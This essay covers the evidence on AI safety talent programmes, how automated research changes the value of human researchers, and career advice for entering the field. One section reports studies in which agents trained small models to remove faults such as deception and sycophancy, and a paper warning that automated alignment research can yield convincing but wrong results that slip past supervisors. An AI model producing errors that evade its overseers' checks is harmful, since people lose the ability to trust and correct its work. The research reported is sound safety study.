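A better evaluation would compare fellows with similar people who did not take part. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for such comparisons at 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or another similar group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave the full cost per outcome. BlueDot reported that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many people the percentage covered.

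Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission. If selection is imprecise, the two groups should be similar except that one took part in the programme. One senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues suggest that early assessments are imprecise. When the researcher later revised the ratings, the average hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The researcher had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

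Employment and publications are often visible online, so the method would not need another survey. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. Small cohorts are a larger problem. MATS makes about 120 offers per cohort. If 80% of 120 fellows and 60% of 60 narrowly rejected applicants later worked in AI safety, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34. Combining several cohorts or programmes would narrow the interval.

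Other fields already study fellowships and grants this way. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* compares researchers who narrowly won a Dutch grant to work abroad with those who narrowly missed it. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, used records of applicants for American biomedical fellowships between 1996 and 2008 and found that the fellowships had a positive effect on later research careers. But other work on the same fellowships found that regression discontinuity does not suit many funding schemes, because officials can depart from reviewers' recommendations. The method would be similarly hard to apply to MATS, because each mentor chooses fellows by different criteria and there is no single cut-off.

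### What the comparison would miss

Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones gives an imperfect estimate of what would have happened if a programme had never existed. Some rejected applicants join another fellowship or reapply and get in later, so the comparison measures what one programme adds to the others available. That is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund the programme, but it would understate the value of all the programmes together. Rejection may also discourage people who would otherwise have kept trying, which would make the programme look more effective than it is.

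Competition for jobs can have the same result. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 similar rejected applicants compete for 120 jobs, and the fellows get 80 of them. The placement rates are 80% and 40%, so the programme appears to add 40 people. But if employers would have filled the same 120 jobs without it, the programme only changed who got them. To find out, evaluators would also have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. Among the organisations Thomas-Walters examined, only 80,000 Hours came close to answering this. It reported 15 headhunting cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

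Another objection is that the people near the cut-off matter less than the best participants. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, expected that the best three in a group of 15 would often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th and 16th candidates would reveal little about the programme's effect on those three. This limitation is serious if organisers can identify the best people in advance, but less serious if first impressions are as unreliable as they seem from the ratings of the 60 junior researchers.

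Some readers suggested admitting people by lottery from the strongest applicants, which would measure the effect on the whole group. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. He also thought admitting slightly weaker fellows could do great harm if very capable AI is only a few years away, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency was a reason to look back at earlier cohorts, because this would not change whom any mentor worked with.

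Kidd agreed that a capable independent evaluator would be better than an internal review, but thought one would need expertise in AI safety that is hard to find. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Those reviews may be good, but other donors and applicants cannot use them. The criticism led ML4Good to publish its own impact assessment, with response rates and full costs, and it plans to compare its next cohort with applicants it rejects.

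## How automated research changes the value of a researcher

The programmes above trained most of their alumni before AI systems could do much research, but someone who starts training now will work alongside systems that can. Whether this makes one more researcher worth less depends on whether AI can do the research without extra people to direct it.

### Adding and multiplying

A forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two cases. In the additive case, people and AI each do some of the research, and progress depends on the total. In the multiplicative case, people become managers of AI researchers, and progress depends on how much AI work they can direct and judge. Let *H* be the number of researchers, each of whom does one unit of research a year unaided. Let *A* be the amount of research AI does on its own in a year, and *k* the amount of AI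 research each person can direct and check.

additive: total research = *H* + *A*

multiplicative: total research = *H* × (1 + *k*)

Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers who each do one unit of research a year, and AI does another 9,000 units. The total is 10,000 units whether AI works independently of the researchers (the additive case) or each researcher directs nine units of AI research (the multiplicative case). The cases differ in how much a newcomer adds. In the additive case, AI would have done its 9,000 units anyway, so the newcomer adds one unit, or 0.01% of the total. In the multiplicative case, the newcomer also directs nine more units of AI research and so adds ten units, or 0.1%.

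Without AI, a newcomer would add one unit to 1,000, which is also 0.1%. If returns to research are logarithmic, the effect on risk depends only on the percentage increase in output. The newcomer's effect on risk therefore falls to a tenth in the additive case. In the multiplicative case it stays the same, even though the newcomer produces ten times as much, because AI has raised everyone else's output too.

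Both cases can occur in the same laboratory. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of engineering and two weeks of choosing the question and checking the answer. If AI does the engineering almost instantly, a researcher who can do the other two weeks of work finishes about five times as many projects, while someone who can only do the engineering adds almost nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as the company's model, Claude, wrote more of the code.

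### What agents could do in 2026

The clearest evidence for the additive case comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could correct ten faults in small models by training them. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

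For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost around $130 in model fees, or about $4 an hour each, excluding GPUs and the initial literature review. A researcher paid $150 an hour cost up to $1,200.

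Anthropic's summary of the study by Chen and colleagues reports that agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six researchers averaged 20%. But it also says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and researchers' scores as directly comparable, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is probably luck.

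Another experiment tested whether human direction helps. The team gave 30 runs a researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores on these tasks. But people had already chosen the faults and written most of the literature that the agents read. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. Removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, although this compares only one run with the review and one without.

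Much research has no score that an agent can try to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data has changed. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference, and gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

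The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. They thought of hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same design. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

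Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The result may also go out of date quickly. Before the experiments, nine of 11 collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

The main runs in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the different results probably reflect the tasks more than the model. AI labour looks close to additive where a benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones, but it seems to need people where nobody has defined success in advance. This is only indirect evidence for the multiplicative case, because Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether an experienced supervisor would have rescued the projects.

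Supervision may also be harder than the formula suggests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Suppose AI produces 100 results, of which 20 are wrong, and acting on a wrong result does as much harm as four correct ones do good. A supervisor who catches 90% of the errors lets two through, so the net benefit is 80 − 8 = 72. A supervisor who catches half lets ten through, and the net benefit is 40. With no checking it is zero, however many results AI produces.

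### The companies' own measures

Figures from AI companies cover far more work than these experiments, but they are self-reported and describe AI research in general. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

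OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit, and an extra researcher cannot direct agents that the organisation lacks the capacity to run.

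According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents directed by Anthropic employees were working six times as many hours as the employees by August, but spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. We would expect this in the multiplicative case, where people's attention limits how much AI can do. But the waiting may also be because employees leave sessions open, since an idle agent costs little.

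Such figures warrant caution. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. Anthropic's new index avoids some of these problems by using internal work records, but Anthropic still classified its own work.

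### Whether to work now or later

Some people think that most useful safety research will happen at "crunch time", shortly before very capable AI arrives, when AI can do much of the research. If so, work done now would matter little. Others argue that people who work now set the agenda for later research and learn to supervise it.

To compare the two views, suppose in the earlier example that research can still lower the risk for another six years, as in models where a career ends when very capable AI arrives. For the first three years, 1,000 people do all the research. For the next three, AI also does 9,000 units a year. The total is 3 × 1,000 + 3 × 10,000 = 33,000 units. The table shows how many units one more person adds.

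| When the person starts | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 33 |
| In three years, equally skilled | 3 | 30 |
| In three years, able to direct a third as much AI research | 3 | 12 |

In both cases, the research done in the first three years is only three units, which supports the view that present output matters little. But in the multiplicative case, someone who arrives late and unprepared adds 21 fewer units than someone who starts now, and 18 of those are due to the weaker supervision that comes with less experience.

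The table also gives every unit of research equal value, which leaves out agenda-setting. A benchmark that made all research in the last three years 0.1% more effective would add the equivalent of 30 units, even in the additive case. The agents in Anthropic's study relied on published techniques, which makes such lasting effects plausible, although most research probably has none.

One reply to the case for starting now is that people may not be needed as supervisors for long. A reader of the post on the two models advised working instead on ways to oversee AI, such as monitoring its reasoning, so that people can use more powerful models without more danger. These methods would help with every research problem, unlike expertise in a single one. Another commenter objected that nobody can measure the danger scientifically, so nobody can know that it has stayed the same. The reader answered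 that a safety team can still judge whether two plans worry it equally. That may be enough to choose between plans, but it leaves the team exposed to the errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

The case for leaving the work to AI has a similar weakness, because more AI research helps only if someone can tell whether it is right. It also assumes that companies will use AI for safety. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the portion used for research done by AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

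Another commenter took a middle position and listed three kinds of problem to work on before crunch time: how to use AI research safely; work that AI will do little to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual research; and problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can solve quickly. On this view, people should leave work to AI only if it will take much less effort later and nothing else depends on having it sooner. A single research discount rate can't be used to tell which work meets those conditions, because it applies to the whole field.

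### Whether employers want fewer juniors

Juniors' share of Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In an April survey, around a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Hiring managers now value autonomy and judgement more than specific technical skills.

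Total technical hiring still grew, and it would have to triple for the number of junior hires to stay the same. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's total headcount also grew, more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while Claude came to write over 90% of code contributions. This counts against a purely additive view of the company's work as a whole, but revenue grew much faster than headcount, so Anthropic might have hired even more people without AI.

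Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The reporter expected human internships to be scarce. None of this evidence is specific to safety researchers, and OpenAI still scheduled a pilot safety fellowship for September. But the evidence is consistent with employers telling MATS in 2025 that they expected AI to take over more routine experiments.

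### What follows for different researchers

Junior researchers who mainly run experiments are the most exposed to automation. In the additive case, AI soon does the same work for a few dollars an hour. In the multiplicative case, their value depends on how quickly they learn to judge results, and they have to compete with AI agents for senior researchers' attention. One Anthropic engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

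Suppose a junior researcher needs four hours of a senior's time each week and produces one unit of research a year, while agents given those hours would produce two. An employer who hires the junior loses one unit a year, or three over three years of training. If the junior has a 30% chance of becoming a senior who adds ten units a year, the expected gain is three units a year, which makes up the loss one year after training ends. If AI no longer needs supervision by then, a senior adds only one unit a year, and making up the loss takes ten years.

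An employer may refuse to invest even in worthwhile training, because the trained person can leave for another organisation. The field would then lose future supervisors, even though each employer had decided sensibly. This gives funders a reason to pay for training that employers won't, if the funders expect that people will still be needed as supervisors.

Senior researchers keep most of their value in the multiplicative case, and organisations without them leave more AI labour unused as AI improves. Even in the additive case, seniors can set agendas and build evaluations before AI takes over that work. But seniority preserves their value only if their judgement is better than the AI's. The runs that started from researchers' ideas did no better than the others, so experience in proposing methods may lose value sooner than skill in deciding what to measure or noticing that a result is wrong.

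People several years from entering the field face the widest range of outcomes. In the example, someone who starts in three years adds three units in the additive case and 12 to 30 in the multiplicative one. If very capable AI arrives within those three years, they add nothing. Long training therefore makes sense mainly for someone who expects very capable AI to take longer than that to arrive and expects people will still have to judge its research. A doctorate spent learning to choose and test research questions could prepare someone to judge that research, but one spent mostly on running experiments would train them for the work agents already do best.

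## How individuals are advised to choose, and what the advice costs them

Several organisations advise people who want to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?* reports that over 10 million people have read its advice and over 3,000 have said they changed career path as a result, or about one reader in 3,300. Probably Good covers other problems as well as AI, while Successif and Halcyon specialise in mid-career changes.

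### Comparing options

80,000 Hours currently asks people to compare jobs on five factors. Immediate impact combines the importance of the problem with the leverage of the role, meaning how much a typical person in it contributes. Personal fit is how well someone can expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that help later. Supportive conditions include pay, colleagues and location. Exploration value is what someone would learn by trying a promising but uncertain path. An earlier version of the framework had only the first four.

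80,000 Hours' *How to make career decisions* recommends thinking of more options before comparing any. It cites a study of 317 strategic decisions, in which managers who had considered more than one option were less disappointed with the result. Readers then choose three to seven factors and can score each option on them from 1 to 5. 80,000 Hours' *Framework worksheet* has a table for this, with room for personal concerns such as the risk of burnout. 80,000 Hours recommends using the scores to check your thinking rather than automatically taking the option with the highest total.

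Adding up scores can give the wrong answer. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* treats fit as a multiplier on a job's average impact. Suppose one job scores 5 for impact and 1 for fit, and another scores 3 for both. Each totals 6, but the products are 5 and 9. A five-point scale also hides very large differences, such as one job doing 100 times as much good as another.

Fit can easily matter more than the choice of path. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Advanced series*, someone would be average in one path and in the top 30% in another. The top 30% in that other path produce twice as much as average, so the second path could be the better choice even if the first does up to twice as much good on average. *AGI safety career advice*, written outside 80,000 Hours, also recommends choosing between research, policy and other roles mainly by fit.

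The value of career capital depends on how long someone can use it. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* calls a year spent becoming 30% more productive "probably a good deal", and expects unusually good opportunities over the next 4 to 15 years. If the person achieves nothing else in that year and all years count equally, they break even after 4.3 years, because the remaining 3.3 years at 1.3 times normal output equal 4.3 normal years. Over 15 years, their total output rises by 21%, or by only 3% at the 20% discount rate that CAIS used for research. But 80,000 Hours expects the most important moments to come when developers first deploy very powerful systems, which would favour preparing now.

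In a May 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date, because a recent graduate has far less influence today than a senior official.

### Cheap tests and fallback plans

80,000 Hours recommends testing a path before committing to it because job performance is hard to predict. In the research it cites, structured interviews were the best predictor of the 13 selection methods compared, but their correlation with job performance was 0.42, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Years of experience had a correlation of 0.07.

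The tests start with 2–5 hours of reading, two hours with someone who works in the area and two hours with a friend who can give an outside view. Talking to three more people and reading a book or two takes another 20 hours, for a total of 26–29. The next step is a project of one to four weeks, followed by an internship, course or trial job lasting 2 to 24 months. People can stop testing when their best guess no longer changes. For people with work experience, 80,000 Hours suggests 20–200 hours of reading about AI and meeting people in the field, followed by applications.

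80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends making three plans and reviewing them every 6 to 24 months. Plan A is the preferred route, Plan B is a set of nearby alternatives and Plan Z is a temporary way to pay the bills. Megan Cansfield, who had studied in China, wanted to advise on international AI agreements. Her Plan B was consulting on China or another job in national security, and her Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations, a field that tends to do well in recessions. In 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

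### The decision to concentrate on advanced AI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new work on helping the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, while few people were working on the risks. It also saw a chance to influence AI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. It had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well while also covering other subjects.

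80,000 Hours largely stopped writing new articles on problems that have no bearing on AI. It kept its existing articles and podcasts, and its job board still lists jobs unrelated to AI, though with a higher standard for including them. It judges work by how much it helps AI go better, so work on pandemics can qualify.

One reader welcomed the new work but wanted 80,000 Hours to do it under a separate name. She argued that smaller organisations could not soon replace a careers service with 13 years of experience, a large audience and the community's trust. She added that even someone who expects AGI within five years needs specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not those specialists share that expectation.

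A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. They said this would not settle how to use the organisation's existing staff and website, and that the existing site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. They acknowledged that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, which could even reduce the organisation's impact on AI. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and said it would watch for signs that it was going wrong.

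The change means that 80,000 Hours has largely decided which problem matters most before readers begin. Someone who expects AGI much later can still use its methods for judging fit, but should give less weight to the jobs it promotes. 80,000 Hours does not think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

### An engineer's choice

Lena, a hypothetical software engineer, earns $250,000 a year and could donate $60,000 of it to AI safety. She has six years in which her work or money could make a difference. We can measure each option in years of an average researcher's work that would not otherwise have happened. All the probabilities below are assumptions.

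If Lena stays in her job and donates a total of $360,000, she funds 1.2 years of research at $300,000 per researcher per year. If half of that research would have happened anyway, she adds 0.6 years, or 0.1 for each year she donates.

She could apply to fellowships while keeping her job. She has a 20% chance of a place, and would use the first year for the fellowship and the search for a job. If she gets a place, she has a 60% chance of a research job for the other five years. With average productivity and a counterfactual share of 0.3, that job adds 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 years. If she finds no research job, she returns to engineering and donates for five years, which adds 0.5. The expected value is

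0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.70

Her third option is to study security in the evenings for a year and then apply to organisations that need to protect AI models. She keeps donating that year and has a 40% chance of a job worth the same 1.5 years. The expected value is 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.00. She could prepare for policy work in the same way, with only a 15% chance of a post. But if few engineers apply for such posts, her counterfactual share might be 0.5, and the job would then add 2.5 years, for an expected value of 0.90.

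| Assumptions | Donate | Fellowships | Security | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.70 | **1.00** | 0.90 |
| Share of 0.2 in research and security | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | **0.90** |
| 25% chance of a policy post | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | **1.10** |
| Donates $100,000 a year, all of it additional | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.93 | **2.13** |

The ranking of security above policy is fragile. Policy comes first if the counterfactual share in security falls below 0.25 or the chance of a policy post rises above 20%. Both changes are well within the uncertainty of the inputs. Fellowships would match security only if Lena had an 80% chance of a place.

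Each year in the security job adds 0.3 years of research, compared with 0.1 from her donations, so trying for the job is worthwhile even if her chance of success is low, provided that she gives up little to try. If her counterfactual share were below 0.1, donating would be better, however good her chances of getting the job. Larger and more effective donations can also make donating the better choice, as the final row of the table shows.

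The result also depends on her keeping her job while she applies. If she resigned to apply for fellowships and lost a year of donations regardless of the outcome, the expected value would fall from 0.70 to 0.62. If she could then find only a job that let her donate half as much, it would fall to 0.40, well below the value of staying.

Lena might also doubt that the security job does good. 80,000 Hours describes a dispute between people who think nobody should work at frontier AI companies and others who want concerned people working at even the most reckless ones. If Lena agrees with the first group, she should count only security jobs elsewhere, and her chance of finding one may be much lower than 40%.

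In *Which careers help the most people?*, 80,000 Hours treats earning to give as a baseline and expects most of its readers to do more good in another way. Lena's example supports this under the first set of assumptions, but a colleague who earns more and is less likely to find a suitable job could reasonably conclude that earning to give would do more good.

### A large audience and few places

A common and long-standing complaint about 80,000 Hours is that it writes for a few exceptional candidates, though many others read it. *Plan your career on paper* describes the site's nine priority paths as some of the world's most competitive careers and says that 99% of people might have a very tough time succeeding in them, though that figure is a rough impression. In about 2018, another critic wrote that friends usually came away from the website feeling demoralised. The site rated each career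 from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to compete in, but did not explain what the ratings meant for an applicant.

80,000 Hours apologised to the people it had discouraged and said others had found the advice motivating. It explained that it had limited staff and expected to do more good by filling a few crucial posts than by advising every graduate. It had once written about less competitive careers such as web design and allied health, but the articles took a long time, attracted little attention and led to no career changes it knew of. It also denied looking down on donors. If it was the main cause, it would rank the decision of an engineer earning $200,000 to start giving $60,000 a year to a fund for the long-term future among its 150 best plan changes.

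This explains why the organisation concentrates on a few people, but the others still bear the consequences when their attempts fail. One reader pointed out that this focus might even drive away some of the exceptional people the organisation wants. A talented person cannot know in advance that they will succeed, and may ignore advice that offers little to those who fail.

The critic from 2018 made a similar point about fallback plans, which most people who aim for highly competitive jobs will need. 80,000 Hours' examples were moving in with parents and working at a deli, sleeping on a friend's sofa and living on savings, or tutoring privately. The critic objected that the deli might not be hiring and the savings might run out. 80,000 Hours answered that fallbacks depend on the person's circumstances and that ordinary career advice already covered them.

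80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* later called the backup plan one of the most important parts of a career plan. The current guide still suggests sleeping on a friend's sofa and working at a café, but it also suggests returning to a previous job and tells people with dependants to plan more carefully. If the fallback is unacceptable, it advises building a safety net before taking the risk. That is better advice, although someone with a mortgage still has to work out how much to save and whether an old employer would take them back.

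Christopher Clay also argued in 2025 that research training draws people away from other work the field needs. In *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, the notes from a workshop for job seekers, an 80,000 Hours adviser reported that people with technical backgrounds often overlook policy, communications and operations. The adviser told them to look for work that they do well and few others can do, even if it isn't what they do best. A good programmer who can explain AI to officials may therefore add more in policy than as one of hundreds applying to do research.

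The adviser also thought most people apply for too few jobs, and admitted making the same mistake. Most of the adviser's recent job offers were for posts they had not planned to apply for until a hiring manager contacted them. Applying more widely makes sense for one person, since 20 independent applications with a 3% chance each give a 46% chance of at least one offer. But different employers often reject the same person for the same reason, so the real chance is probably lower. And if everyone applies for twice as many jobs, applicants do twice the work while the number of posts stays the same.

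### What happened to experienced applicants

Interviews published in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals who had tried to enter AI safety and seven leaders and recruiters give some idea of the burden of these applications. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the subject, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found work from those still trying, so the results cannot show how often applicants succeed.

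Most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and similar activities. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One applied for a post managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Another reached the last interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier work.

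Applicants spend most of the time that such hiring takes. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. If each took four hours, applicants spent 2,680 hours in total. The interviewers heard of reading times from 30 seconds to five minutes per application, so a first look at all of them would take the employer between 6 and 56 hours. The interviewers' cautious estimate assumes that only a tenth of the applicants made a real effort, in which case those people still spent 268 hours on one vacancy.

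Many applicants learned little from applying. Seven interviewees wanted better feedback, because they rarely learned from a rejection whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that rewarded attending the community's events and knowing its vocabulary more than professional competence. This weakens the advice to treat applications as low-effort tests of fit, because an applicant who is rejected without a reason after eight hours of tests learns little about whether they suit the work.

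Employers had difficulties too. Some candidates sent CVs so closely tailored to the advertisement that they could not be genuine, and could not discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Another recruiter usually found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Careful selection is therefore reasonable, but employers do not need long forms from hundreds of people they could reject after a short one.

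Seven of the professionals reached a point where they could no longer justify continuing to apply. Five had started independent projects, including consultancies and paid services, and three more were considering it. Some were glad to have stopped applying because it gave them time to contribute. Three had received career transition grants or paid fellowships, but others found such grants hard to understand from outside. Whether someone can afford to keep trying therefore depends partly on savings or a partner's income, so those who continue are not necessarily the best candidates.

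One interviewee suggested learning from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national test of writing, analysis and communication. Every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed got two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer that could run such a scheme, so separate organisations would have to accept a shared test and pay for the trial period. Sharing only the first stage of testing would still let someone like Lena apply to ten employers without doing ten sets of tests.
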